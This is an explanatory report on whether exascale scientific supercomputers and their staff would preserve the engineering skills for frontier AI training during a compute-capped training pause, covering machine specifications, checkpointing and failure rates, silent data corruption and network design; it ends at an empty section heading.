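# Exascale scientific supercomputing as a reserve of the engineering skill needed for frontier AI training

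## What would a training pause stop, and which large machines would keep running?

A training pause is an agreed halt to the training of AI models above a set amount of computation. It would stop frontier training, meaning training at or near the largest scale and highest capability of the day. Government laboratories would keep simulating climate, nuclear weapons and new materials on machines with tens of thousands of processors, and cloud companies would keep renting out similar hardware. Would the people who run scientific supercomputers keep the skill to restart frontier training after a pause?

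A reserve of engineering skill would make it easier both to resume training after a pause and to break the pause. No pause has ever taken effect, so nobody has measured how much skill would survive one. Engineers have measured a good deal about the machines, and any estimate has to start from those measurements.

A training pause would usually be defined by a compute cap, a limit on the total FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) that a training run may use. Supercomputers are commonly rated by speed, in FLOP per second, so whether a run stays under the cap depends on its length as well as the machine's speed. According to Lockwood's online technical notes on supercomputers, the benchmark run that put the Chinese machine LineShine at the top of the world ranking in June 2026 took 4.5 hours. At 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, that comes to about 3.6 × 10²² FLOP. Under an illustrative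 cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, LineShine could run at that speed for a little over five days before reaching the limit.

### How one job fills a whole machine

Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has a typical structure. (Its name is unrelated to frontier training.) It is made up of servers called nodes, and the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Frontier User Guide* lists 9,856 of them in 77 cabinets. Each node has one ordinary processor, or CPU, and four accelerators, which are processors, usually GPUs, that do many arithmetic operations in parallel. Frontier therefore has 39,424 accelerators. Some descriptions give double that number because each accelerator contains two chips that the software treats as separate GPUs.

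The interconnect, the high-speed network that joins the nodes, is much slower than the chips' own memory. On Frontier, each GPU chip can read its memory at 1.6 terabytes per second. Each node has eight such chips and 100 gigabytes per second of network bandwidth. That leaves 12.5 gigabytes per second for each chip if they share it evenly, which is 128 times slower than the memory. Much of the skill in large-scale computing is arranging the work so that processors seldom have to wait for data from another node.

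*Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes an example of this arrangement, a simulation of a whole human brain on 18,432 nodes. The model has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, and each node simulates about 4.7 million neurons on average. At each step of simulated time, a node computes which of its neurons fire and sends those signals to the nodes that hold the receiving neurons.

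Training an AI model follows a similar pattern. In the simplest arrangement, every accelerator holds a full copy of the model and uses a different batch of examples to compute a gradient, a list of small corrections to the numbers that make up the model. The accelerators then add their gradients together so that every copy makes the same correction, and the next step begins. Engineers call this addition a collective operation because many processors combine data at once. A model too big for one accelerator's memory must be split across several, which then also have to exchange data in the middle of every step.

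High Performance Linpack (HPL), the benchmark behind the world ranking of supercomputers, solves an enormous set of simultaneous equations. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) describes a run with 28,773,888 unknowns on 9,234 nodes of Aurora, the machine at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The table of coefficients alone takes up about 6.6 petabytes, far more than any node could hold, so the software cut it into small square blocks and dealt them out in turn to 55,404 processes, one for each GPU. Each step clears a strip 384 columns wide. A few processes work out the strip and broadcast the result, the processes swap rows among themselves, and every GPU updates its share of the remaining table.

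There are about 75,000 such steps. HPL on N equations takes roughly ⅔N³ FLOP, here 1.6 × 10²², so at the speed Goto and colleagues report, the run must have lasted about 4.4 hours, with almost five steps a second. With n columns left to clear, a step's arithmetic is proportional to n² and its network traffic to n. Arithmetic therefore limits the speed at the start, and the network matters more and more towards the end. Overall, each node ran at 78.8% of the speed one node reaches alone. The shortfall combines network delays, uneven loads and differences in problem size, which the published figures do not separate.

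### The five exascale machines

TOP500 has ranked the world's fastest computers by their Linpack speed every June and November since 1993. An exascale machine sustains at least 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (one exaflop/s) on that test, and five machines on the list qualify. The speeds and power figures below come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), its summary of the June list. The mixed-precision column shows results from a second benchmark that uses shorter, less exact numbers.

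| Machine | Site | Processors | Linpack (exaflop/s) | Mixed precision (exaflop/s) | Gain | Power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | National Supercomputing Centre, Shenzhen, China | LX2 CPUs with 304 cores, no GPUs | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6× | 42.2 |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, US | AMD MI300A, a CPU and GPU in one package | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2× | 29.7 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US | AMD CPUs and MI250X GPUs | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4× | 24.6 |
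| Aurora | Argonne National Laboratory, US | Intel CPUs and GPUs | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5× | 38.7 |
| JUPITER Booster | Jülich Supercomputing Centre, Germany | Nvidia GH200, a CPU paired with a GPU | 1.000 | 7.92 | 7.9× | 15.8 |

TOP500 (2026) announced on 16 November 2026 that the top ten systems had not changed since June. Only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the fewest in the list's history. Judging by the list, the leading centres spent those months operating machines they had already installed.

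El Capitan exists mainly for nuclear weapons work. Its uses include maintaining the ageing stockpile, designing new warheads and developing AI assistants trained on classified data, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024), so it does some AI training too. Frontier serves large-scale modelling, simulation and AI, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer*. Aurora does similar open scientific work. *Towards exascale fully relativistic pseudopotential density functional theory calculations* (2026) used both Aurora and Frontier to calculate how electrons behave in materials. TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe’s First Exascale System* (2025) describes JUPITER as Europe's flagship for scientific and industrial research.

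LineShine is used for climate and ocean science, biomedicine, industrial simulation and AI, according to Shenzhen Government Online. One drug-discovery job that Dongarra describes screened 10 trillion candidate compounds in 22.6 hours on 20,480 nodes. Researchers have also trained AI models on the machine, including one that predicts the forces between atoms, using sixteen processes on each node (*Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, 2026).

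The same work used a second Chinese machine, the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer, which has 5,632 nodes with eight accelerators each. Its total of 45,056 accelerators is roughly the same as El Capitan's, but it is not among the five TOP500 machines in the table. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* reports that China stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021, and that two others, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, became known only through scientific papers. The largest commercial AI clusters are also missing from the list. Working out which machines would keep running under a pause therefore requires looking well beyond the five in the table.

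### Why Linpack speed is a poor guide to AI training

Linpack uses double precision, which stores each number in 64 bits and keeps about sixteen significant digits. Many simulations need that precision because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Neural networks tolerate rounding errors much better. According to the website of the HPL-MxP project, which runs the mixed-precision benchmark, machine learning gets the results it needs at 32 bits and even fewer. Shorter numbers take up less memory, and a chip can process more of them at once.

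HPL-MxP solves the same kind of equations as Linpack, but faster, because it first finds a rough solution in low precision. It then computes the remaining error in 64-bit arithmetic and corrects the solution, repeating these two steps until the answer is as accurate as Linpack's. On Aurora, engineers stored the table of coefficients in a 16-bit format, which takes a quarter of the memory of 64-bit, so they could solve for twice as many unknowns. Aurora reached 11.64 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, compared with 1.012 exaflop/s on Linpack.

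LineShine gained far less, and the processor specifications that Dongarra gives show why. One LX2 chip peaks at 60.3 trillion FLOP per second with 64-bit numbers, 120.6 with 32-bit and 241.2 with 16-bit. Each halving of the number's length only doubles the speed, so LineShine could gain at most a factor of four, and it gained 3.6. The GPUs in the other four machines devote much more of their circuitry to low-precision matrix multiplication, the operation that dominates AI training. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) also attributes the small gain to a CPU-only design without dedicated low-precision accelerators.

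The machines rank differently on Linpack than in mixed precision. El Capitan is slower than LineShine on Linpack but more than twice as fast in mixed precision. JUPITER, last of the five on Linpack, ties with LineShine in mixed precision on about three-eighths of the power, though this comparison is approximate because the power figures are for Linpack. The difference is largest for CHIE-4, a machine outside the exascale group that the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank built with Nvidia's B200 chips. It ranked 21st in June, with a Linpack speed one-sixteenth of LineShine's, but its mixed-precision score was 3.3 exaflop/s, or 42% of LineShine's.

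Some of CHIE-4's gain may be an artefact of low precision. Lockwood points out in *HPL MxP* that halving the precision of the main calculation, from 16 bits to 8, roughly doubles the score without solving a harder problem. Scores from 8-bit runs began to appear around November 2025, and the rules now require at least 16 bits. SoftBank's score for CHIE-4 was already on the list that month. Even if that score were halved, CHIE-4's gain would still be about twelvefold, larger than that of any of the five exascale machines.

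A machine's mixed-precision speed is a better guide to AI training than its Linpack speed, but a real training run would be slower, because the mixed-precision benchmark runs for only hours on one well-defined mathematical problem. El Capitan would need 6.4 days to use 10²⁴ FLOP at its Linpack speed, but about 17 hours at its mixed-precision speed. A regulator who used the Linpack speed to estimate how long a run must take to break a compute cap could overestimate the time by a factor of nine.

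### Running a cluster and training a model

A machine of this size is hard to run whatever arithmetic it uses, and much of the difficulty is the same for science and for AI. The first of the four skills needed is fault tolerance. Parts fail all the time, and staff must keep a job going when they do, mostly by saving copies of its state from which it can restart. The second is networking, which keeps tens of thousands of processors in step. The third is feeding tens of megawatts into one building and removing the heat. The fourth is scheduling, which means deciding which job runs on which nodes, and when.

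These are cluster skills, a cluster being any set of nodes that work together over a network. Aurora's benchmark campaign relied almost entirely on them. Goto and colleagues expanded the Linpack run from 5,439 nodes to 9,234 without proposing any new mathematics. The speed per node held at about 110 trillion FLOP per second, though a less careful expansion might well have reduced it. They placed each process next to the memory, GPU and network card it used, enlarged network software queues that had overflowed, and rerouted some collective traffic after it stalled at scale.

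They had little time on the full machine, so they could seldom change one setting and compare the results. They graded the evidence for each choice, and most choices rested on what they had seen during large runs or on reasoning from the hardware. This kind of knowledge comes from access to a very large machine and from people who were there when something broke. A training pause would leave a scientific laboratory with both.

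Model skill covers designing the network, choosing and cleaning the training data, choosing the settings that control how fast the model learns, and judging from early numbers whether a run that takes months of computing is going wrong. Staff at a supercomputing centre can be excellent at the four cluster skills without having done any of this, and a researcher can design models well while leaving the machine to others. During a pause, staff at places like Oak Ridge and Livermore would practise the cluster skills every day. Teams could practise model skill only below the cap, and nobody has shown how well experience with small models prepares a team for very large ones.

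Running a cluster and training a model sometimes require overlapping skills. Oak Ridge's guide to Frontier warns users about FP16, one of the two common 16-bit number formats, because Frontier's GPUs round its smallest values down to zero, and some AI models then fail to learn. The guide recommends the other format, BF16. A team that didn't know this would see only that its model wasn't improving, and might spend weeks looking for the fault in the model's design. Engineers who knew only how to run the cluster could keep the run going without noticing that the model had stopped learning, since every node would be healthy.

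## How do operators keep a machine useful when its parts fail every few hours?

Fault tolerance is the easiest of the four cluster skills to compare because operators have counted failures on both scientific supercomputers and AI training clusters. The basic defence on both is the checkpoint, a saved copy of a job's state. A job that saves checkpoints too rarely has to repeat hours of work after each failure, but saving them too often takes up time it could spend computing.

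Graziani, Lusch and Messer (2026), in *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency*, calculated the balance for Frontier and the share of machine time it leaves for science, which they call the computational efficiency.

### Why the Frontier study counts failures per node-hour

Engineers usually measure reliability as the mean time between failures, in hours, which suits a machine running one job. Frontier runs many jobs at once, some on a few nodes and some on thousands, and a bigger job has more parts that can fail. Graziani and colleagues therefore count failures per node-hour, meaning one node working for one hour. On this measure, a 2,000-node job that runs for one hour has the same risk of failure as a 1,000-node job that runs for two.

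One study of Frontier's node-failure logs estimated a rate of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ failures per node-hour, or one every 50,000 node-hours. At that rate, a single busy node would run for an average of 5.7 years before failing. Across the 9,408 nodes the study counts, slightly fewer than the current user guide lists, a node would fail about every 5.3 hours. The true failure rate is probably a little higher, because a system fault can crash a job without taking down any node.

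### How often to save

A job loses time writing checkpoints, repeating the work that a failure destroyed, and restarting, which means reading the checkpoint back in and setting up again. Longer gaps between checkpoints reduce the writing and increase the repeated work. Restarts take about as long either way, so they hardly affect the choice of interval.

Let W be the work done between two checkpoints, C the cost of writing one, and R the failure rate, with W and C in node-hours. Writing adds C/W to every node-hour of useful work. A failure arrives on average about halfway between checkpoints and destroys W/2, so repeated work adds RW/2. The sum of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

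W = √(2C/R)

J. W. Young published this rule in 1974, using hours instead of node-hours. It holds when failures are rare compared with checkpoints. When failures are more frequent, Graziani and colleagues solve a fuller equation, 1 − RW = e^(−R(W + C)), adapted from J. T. Daly's 2006 work.

In one example, a 2,000-node job on Frontier uses 37 node-hours to write a checkpoint, so the best interval between checkpoints is 1,925 node-hours, or about 58 minutes. Small departures from that interval waste little, but saving every 12 minutes or every five hours loses about 5% of the job's computing time.

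### What the study found, and what it assumed

To get a realistic mixture of jobs, Graziani and colleagues took 331,640 from Frontier's 2024 records. They kept only jobs from the facility's two main allocation programmes and dropped single-node jobs, which are mostly tests. Users tend to request far more time than they need, and the average job ran for 46% of its request, so the researchers shortened every request in the same proportion. They then calculated the expected loss for each job, assuming it saved at its own best interval.

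Efficiency came out at 95.7%. Repeated work took 2.8% of the machine's time, checkpoints 1.2% and restarts 0.3%. If jobs saved nothing until they finished, efficiency would fall to 91.4%. With checkpoints but ten times the failure rate, it would be 88.6%, a case meant to illustrate a new machine whose staff are still finding its faults.

The researchers measured the failure rate in this study, but the 95.7% comes from a model. They did not know which of the 331,640 jobs had failed, and used the job records only for sizes and durations. They also do not show that Frontier's users save checkpoints at the best interval. They applied one failure rate to every program, although they think programs that stress the hardware differently very likely fail at different rates, and they assumed that every checkpoint was 200 gigabytes per node. They left out jobs that hang without crashing and slowdowns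 caused by network congestion, both of which matter in AI training.

The average also looks good because most of the jobs were small. Frontier has about 82 million node-hours in a year, so the 331,640 jobs averaged at most about 250 each. At one failure per 50,000 node-hours, a job of that size has a 0.5% chance of being hit by one. A frontier AI training run is a single job that fills a machine for weeks or months and will certainly be hit by failures.

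### When one job fills the machine

The study's inputs can be used to estimate what Frontier would lose if one long job occupied all of it, a case Graziani and colleagues do not report. The job would have to save 1.9 petabytes from 9,408 nodes at each checkpoint. Frontier's central storage accepts about 6 terabytes per second in practice, so each checkpoint would take 5.2 minutes, and under the square-root rule the job would write one about every 58 minutes.

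Writing checkpoints would then take about 8% of the time. Failures every 5.3 hours would each destroy about half an hour of work, or another 10%, and restarts would add a little under 2%. These add up to roughly a fifth, but the simple sum counts some minutes twice, and the study's full equations give 18%. The table compares this with smaller jobs, all long enough to write many checkpoints.

| Nodes in the job | Time between failures | Time to write a checkpoint | Time lost |
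|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 hours | 17 seconds | about 1% |
| 2,000 | 25 hours | 67 seconds | about 4% |
| 9,408 | 5.3 hours | 5.2 minutes | about 18% |

The time lost to each checkpoint grows in proportion to the job's size because all the nodes share one storage system. Doubling the number of nodes doubles the data to write, so each checkpoint takes twice as long and keeps twice as many nodes waiting. The node-hours lost per checkpoint therefore rise with the square of the job's size, from 37 for the 2,000-node job to about 820 for the whole machine.

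If each node saves its checkpoint to its own storage, the pause doesn't grow with the size of the machine. Every node writes its 200 gigabytes at the same time, so ten thousand nodes take no longer than ten. At an illustrative 4 gigabytes per second per node, the pause would last 50 seconds, and a job using the whole machine would lose about 7% of its time instead of 18%. However, a node's local copy may be unreachable after the node fails, so a second copy must be kept elsewhere. Graziani and colleagues expect future machines to fail more often per node-hour than today's, and they urge designers to use node-local storage or dedicated hardware that forwards checkpoints while the computation continues.

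### AI training saves less and restarts more slowly

A training run has much less to save than a simulation of the same size. In the brain simulation on LineShine, every node holds different neurons, so the checkpoint has to include all of them. In training, groups of accelerators hold identical copies of the model, so saving one copy is enough. Training checkpoints are often terabytes in size, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Their size depends on the model, not the number of accelerators. Frontier's storage could write a 20-terabyte checkpoint in about three seconds.

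AI companies still try to avoid shared storage, which they often reach over a slow secondary network. ByteDance's system copies the training state into each server's ordinary memory and onto its local disk while the fast network is idle during each step. It puts a second copy on a server in a different group, because engineers sometimes remove a whole group at once. The system can save after every step, which takes less than 0.9% of the run's time.

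Once saving is that fast, very little work is repeated, and most of the remaining loss comes from restarting. Restarts were the smallest of Frontier's losses, with a fixed setup time of two seconds, but they are the biggest problem for the largest training runs.

In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) found 6.5 failures per thousand node-days on a Meta cluster with 16,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs and 2.3 on one with 8,000. Frontier's rate is about 0.5, but the comparison favors Frontier because Meta's nodes held eight GPUs each and Meta counted every job failure it could attribute to hardware. They calculated that a run on all 16,000 GPUs would be productive 70% of the time with hourly checkpoints and 93% with five-minute checkpoints. The calculation is the same as the Frontier study's, except that it assumes that writing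 a checkpoint takes no time.

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, described a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs that was productive 95–97% of the time, with 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers per day. At 100,000 GPUs, they estimated that failures would come every 18 minutes and restarts would take up to ten. A ten-minute restart would leave eight of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%, before subtracting time spent repeating lost work.

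A failure every 18 minutes is more frequent than scale alone would predict. With eight GPUs to a server, a 100,000-GPU cluster would fail about every 50 minutes at the 32,000-GPU job's rate, so the larger cluster seems to have failed nearly three times as often per server. This may be because new machines are often unreliable at first. Restarts also take longer at larger scale. Opening the network connections among the GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step.

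### Keeping spare machines ready

Finding a replacement for the failed server can be one of the slowest parts of a restart. When Meta's job released all its GPUs and requested a new set from the company's cloud system, the wait could reach five minutes. Keeping a few GPUs in reserve eliminated most of that wait. Wan and colleagues keep a pool of servers that have already passed their checks and loaded their software. They use past failure rates to choose a pool size that will cover the day's failures on 99 days in 100. At Frontier's failure rate, the same rule would require about ten spare nodes, or 0.1% of the machine, if each repair took a day.

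*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) estimates a much larger reserve. The study covers 2.5 years and 11.7 million GPU-hours on Delta, a University of Illinois system for science and AI research with 448 A100 GPUs and 608 newer H100s. The H100s come in the same GH200 package that JUPITER uses. In a simulation, a month-long job on all 608 H100s needed 31 spare GPUs, or 5%, to be available 99.9% of the time if each recovery took 2.2 hours, the average on the H100 nodes. Five-minute recoveries would reduce the reserve to 2%.

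These percentages probably overstate what a large cluster needs. Each node was available about 99.3% of the time, so on average only one of the 152 H100 nodes would be down. Most of the 5% is there in case several nodes fail together, and the share needed for that shrinks as a cluster grows. The finding about recovery time should hold at any size.

Cui and colleagues also found that each of the newer H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as an A100, which they suspect is due to the H100's larger memory. The H100s did better on the links between GPUs, which had no failures, though their record covers only 146 days. Most kinds of GPU error ended nearly every job they affected. In November 2024 one memory error ended a job that had been running for almost 23 hours, and the node did not take new work until 19 hours later. Only 2% of Delta's jobs used more than four GPUs, so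 most of its users have had little reason to learn how to keep large jobs running through failures.

### Carrying on without the failed part

Faster restarts were not enough for Meta at 100,000 GPUs, so Salpekar and colleagues divided the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, each a group of thousands of GPUs holding a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its replica stops. The others wait up to 60 seconds for it, use a coordinating service to determine which replicas are healthy, and keep adding up their gradients without the failed one.

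Meanwhile, the failed replica gets a replacement GPU and restarts. It copies the current state of the model from the healthy replicas while they work through their next step, and at the end of that step it contributes a gradient of zero. The sum therefore contains only the healthy replicas' gradients. Every replica, including the returning one, applies this sum and ends up with the same model. The returning replica trains normally from the next step.

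This cut the stall after each failure from ten minutes to three and raised productive time from 44% to 80%. Meta still writes a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps in case the whole system has to restart. At 20 seconds a step, that is every 33 minutes, which is longer than the average gap between failures, so a run that relied only on these checkpoints would often fail before reaching the next one.

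Both results rest on limited evidence. The stall time comes from a single experiment on 98,000 GPUs, because repeating it would have been too expensive. The conclusion that losing replicas doesn't harm the finished model is an extrapolation from tests on 256 GPUs.

Other groups have built similar systems at smaller scale, some on AMD chips, which matters for laboratories whose machines use AMD. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Large-Scale Training*, tested open-source software of this kind on four servers with 32 AMD GPUs. A group of GPUs rejoining the run loaded an eight-billion-parameter model from a healthy peer in 0.56 seconds. A later article from PyTorch, the project behind a widely used AI programming framework, describes a test on 128 GPUs from AMD's MI300 family, which includes El Capitan's processors. The engineers deliberately caused a failure every three minutes.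 The number of active workers varied between 8 and 16, but the model still learned at close to the normal pace.

Another method gives each share of the training data to more than one group, so that another group can supply a failed node's contribution. In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated this for up to 600,000 GPUs and found that training finished 40–50% sooner than with plain duplication. The method requires two to three times as much computing.

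It is hard to say which of these methods works best because, according to *FailBench* (2026), no published study had compared them on one cluster with the same schedule of failures. The percentages from Meta, ByteDance and Frontier come from different hardware and use different definitions of lost time, so a gap of a few points between them means little.

Most simulations cannot use these methods. If a node in a climate model fails, its part of the atmosphere is lost, and the whole job has to go back to the last checkpoint. Graziani and colleagues contrast this with a training run, which loses only an inessential piece of one gradient. Staff who had spent a pause running simulations would therefore have had little practice with the technique that the largest training runs now depend on.

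### Failures that raise no alarm

Hangs are harder to notice than crashes. When a job hangs, its processors wait for one another and logging stops, often until a timer runs out after 30 or 60 minutes. Hangs made up 9.9% of the incidents that Wan and colleagues recorded over three months. Their software collects a snapshot of what every process is doing, treats the majority as healthy, and removes the whole group of servers that contains the outliers. This removes some healthy servers, but leaving accelerators idle costs more. At Meta, timeouts in group communication accounted for 9% of the interruptions on 32,000 GPUs, and faulty switches and cables for another 5%. If Frontier is at all similar, the failures that its study left out are common enough to matter.

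Silent data corruption is harder still, because a chip gives a wrong answer without an error message and the job carries on. In training, the error then spreads to every copy of the model the next time their gradients are added together. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), the team that trained Google's Gemini model estimated that such an event could affect training every one to two weeks.

Other counts are difficult to compare with that one. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions in training Meta's Llama 3 to silent corruption. In Meta's later run on 32,000 GPUs, 37 interruptions (5.5%) fell into a broader category that includes other numerical faults. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jumped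 by more than ten million. The engineers identified the server that had held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

The size of an error is a poor guide to the harm it does. Some large errors fade as training continues, as *TrainSDC* describes, while others bias every later correction. Engineers therefore look for suspicious changes in the model as it trains. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) proposes flagging updates that look likely to disrupt learning and recomputing the last step, which works if the fault was momentary.

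When a chip keeps going wrong, operators have to find its server. Meta runs the same short piece of training repeatedly, with every source of randomness turned off, and looks for servers whose results differ. When ByteDance's ordinary tests miss the fault, engineers split the servers into groups and replay the job on each, then regroup them a different way and replay it again. A single faulty server makes one group fail each time, and it is the only server in both failing groups. With 24 servers, for instance, they might first use six groups of four consecutive servers, then six groups that each take every sixth server. If the group holding servers 12 to 15 fails, and later the group holding 1, 7, 13 and 19, the faulty server is number 13. In 19 very large jobs, Wan and colleagues needed this procedure for only 1.23% of failures. Removing an obviously faulty server dealt with 33%, restarting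 with no other change 23%, and going back to an earlier version of the code 9%.

The Frontier study's failure rate counts nodes that fail, so it leaves out silent corruption, in which a node keeps running but produces wrong results. Silent corruption also affects scientific simulations, but many of them can be checked against a physical law. The total energy or mass in a closed system should stay constant, and a drift suggests that something is wrong. Training has no such check, because nobody knows in advance what a model's parameters should be. Detecting corruption there takes people who know how a healthy run normally behaves, which is closer to model skill than to cluster skill.

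### What a supercomputing team would have to relearn

Meta's engineers and the Frontier researchers use essentially the same equations to choose a checkpoint interval, so anyone who can choose one for a climate model can choose one for a training run. The routine habits of testing nodes and removing bad ones also carry over from scientific computing to AI training. Kokolis and colleagues built their clusters around Slurm, a scheduler from scientific computing, and had it check the health of every node regularly. They said they wanted to prevent a faulty node from ever causing a second job to fail.

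People have also moved between the fields. Franck Cappello and Sheng Di, who co-wrote *SPARe*, had earlier analysed about 2,000 days of job failures on an IBM Blue Gene/Q supercomputer. This is one example of scientific computing expertise contributing to AI training, but it concerns research on methods, so it is little evidence of whether operations staff could make the same change.

Fast recovery would be new to many laboratory engineers. Graziani and colleagues suggest that future machines set aside replacement nodes in advance and restart jobs without returning them to the queue. ByteDance and Meta already do both. A ten-minute restart takes up about 3% of the time when failures are 5.3 hours apart, which a laboratory could tolerate, but more than half when they are 18 minutes apart.

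The causes of failure are also harder to separate in training. ByteDance's engineers change the code throughout a run that may last months, and deliberate restarts for changes to code or data made up 17% of the incidents they recorded. When a run breaks just after such a change, the new code and the hardware are equally plausible causes. A supercomputing team would need practice at telling them apart, working closely with the model's designers.

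Some of this practice doesn't require training a large model. Salpekar and colleagues could not regularly test on 100,000 GPUs, so they built an emulator that runs the control software on ordinary CPUs and skips the arithmetic. It showed that their method for agreeing on which replicas were healthy would take nine seconds at full scale. They reduced that to 0.7 seconds before the GPU cluster was ready, and later measured the same time on the real cluster. A team could rehearse failures this way throughout a pause without approaching a compute cap, though engineers could not learn to recognise a faulty GPU from an emulator that skips the arithmetic.

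## How much does running a supercomputer's network teach about an AI cluster's network?

Unlike a dead node, a bad cable may not stop a job, but it can slow down every processor in it. Network teams therefore spend much of their time finding bad links and preventing congestion. Frontier, El Capitan and Aurora all use HPE's Slingshot interconnect. Large AI clusters mostly use InfiniBand, a network standard about 25 years old that is also common in scientific computing, or versions of Ethernet adapted for heavy traffic between GPUs.

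### How Slingshot works

Slingshot's switches are connected in a layout called a dragonfly. Flux Framework's *Slingshot Interconnect* describes it for El Capitan's family of machines, and *Scaling MPI Applications on Aurora* (Ibeid, Sakarda and colleagues, 2025) gives the details for Aurora. Each Aurora cabinet holds 64 nodes and 32 switches, and every switch has a cable to every other switch in the cabinet. Each cabinet also has an optical cable to each of the other 165. A packet, one of the small units into which a network divides a message, therefore needs at most three hops between switches: one to the switch with the optical cable to the destination's cabinet, one across that cable, and one to the destination's switch.

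This design needs few optical cables, which are more expensive and more fragile than copper ones. About 13,700 are enough to join every pair of Aurora's compute cabinets. But the direct route between two cabinets carries only 50 gigabytes per second each way. The 64 nodes in a cabinet can together send 12,800 gigabytes per second, so if they all sent data directly to one other cabinet, they would send it at 1/256 of their full speed.

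Slingshot avoids this with adaptive routing. Its switches check how busy the possible paths are, and when the direct cable is congested, they send packets through a third cabinet. The detour uses two long cables instead of one, but there are 164 other compute cabinets to go through.

Rerouting packets doesn't help when many nodes send data to the same node at once, a pattern called incast. The packets pile up at the last switch and can block unrelated traffic behind them. Slingshot's switches identify the senders causing the congestion and slow only those, so other traffic can pass.

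Piarulli, Faltelli and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Impact of Congestion in Modern HPC Interconnects*, timed collectives on half of the nodes while the other half flooded the network. On LUMI, a Finnish machine with Slingshot and the same GPUs as Frontier, the collectives ran at close to normal speed on up to 256 nodes. On Leonardo in Italy, which uses an older generation of InfiniBand, incast made some of the same collectives five times slower with only 32 to 64 nodes.

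The LUMI tests used less than 9% of its GPU nodes. Slingshot did less well in a different congestion test that Ibeid and colleagues ran on 9,658 of Aurora's nodes. Background traffic raised the average delay for an eight-byte message from 3.1 to 7.1 microseconds. For the slowest 1% of messages, the delay rose from at least 5.2 microseconds to at least 55.

### How AI clusters are wired

AI clusters usually use a fat-tree network. Each server connects to a switch in the bottom layer, and each bottom switch connects to many switches in the layer above, with as much bandwidth going up to them as down to its servers. Any half of the cluster can then exchange data with the other half at full speed. On the Aurora supercomputer, the cables between compute cabinets can carry only about 65% of what the nodes' network cards can send.

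*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) explains that fat trees become awkward at very large sizes. Three layers of fast Ethernet switches, each with 64 ports of 800 gigabits per second, can join only 65,536 GPUs. OpenAI and Microsoft therefore build clusters that split each GPU's connection into four or eight slower ones, each leading to a separate network called a plane.

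With eight planes, the same switch has 512 ports of 100 gigabits per second. Each bottom switch connects to 256 GPUs below and 256 switches above, and each upper switch connects to 512 bottom switches. Two layers can then connect 131,072 GPUs (512 × 256), using three-fifths of the switches and two-thirds of the optical parts that three layers would need.

A network reaches full speed only if traffic spreads evenly across its paths. Ordinary Ethernet routing sends a whole message along one path, chosen without regard to load, so two large messages can land on the same path and each get half its speed. In a test on 64 GPUs, Araujo and colleagues found that because of such collisions, a large all-reduce, the operation that sums gradients across GPUs, generally reached only half the possible speed.

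OpenAI's replacement protocol, MRC, spreads each message's packets over as many as 256 paths and stops using a path when a packet goes missing on it. OpenAI also turned off automatic rerouting in the switches, because two systems reacting to the same fault made the network harder to understand. In Nvidia's system, described in *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026), the switches still choose a path for each packet, as on Slingshot, and the network cards balance traffic across the planes. Spectrum-X reached 98% of its theoretical speed on test clusters of about 1,000 GPUs. An engineer from Frontier or Aurora would probably find Nvidia's system more familiar than OpenAI's.

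GPUs that sit close together also have a faster local network. On servers with H100 GPUs, Nvidia's local links are about eight times as fast as the main network, and its newer GB200 racks connect 72 GPUs with such links. Frontier's equivalent links run only within a node. According to Graziani and colleagues, they carry up to 200 gigabytes per second each way between two chips in the same GPU, but at most 50 between chips in different GPUs. Engineers who had worked only on Frontier would not have practiced dividing a model among 72 closely linked GPUs.

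### What the traffic consists of

A typical physical simulation divides space into blocks and gives one to each processor. At every step, processors swap the values along the edges of their blocks, which is called a halo exchange. Many simulations also add up numbers across all processors, often just one from each, for example to check whether the answer has settled. Nekbone, a fluid-flow test program, does both in every cycle and kept over 95% of its efficiency on up to 4,096 of Aurora's nodes. Other simulations send more data over long distances. HACC, which models the growth of galaxies, does so to calculate gravity between distant regions, and was 97% as efficient on 8,192 nodes as on 128.

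*The Big Send-off* (Singh, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports that training relies on a few kinds of collective and sends far larger messages, usually tens to hundreds of megabytes. Besides the all-reduce, the main ones are the all-gather, which gives every GPU a full copy of data that was spread among them, and the reduce-scatter, which adds the GPUs' data together and leaves each with one part of the total. With 32-bit numbers, the gradient takes four gigabytes for every billion parameters.

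### One all-reduce in numbers

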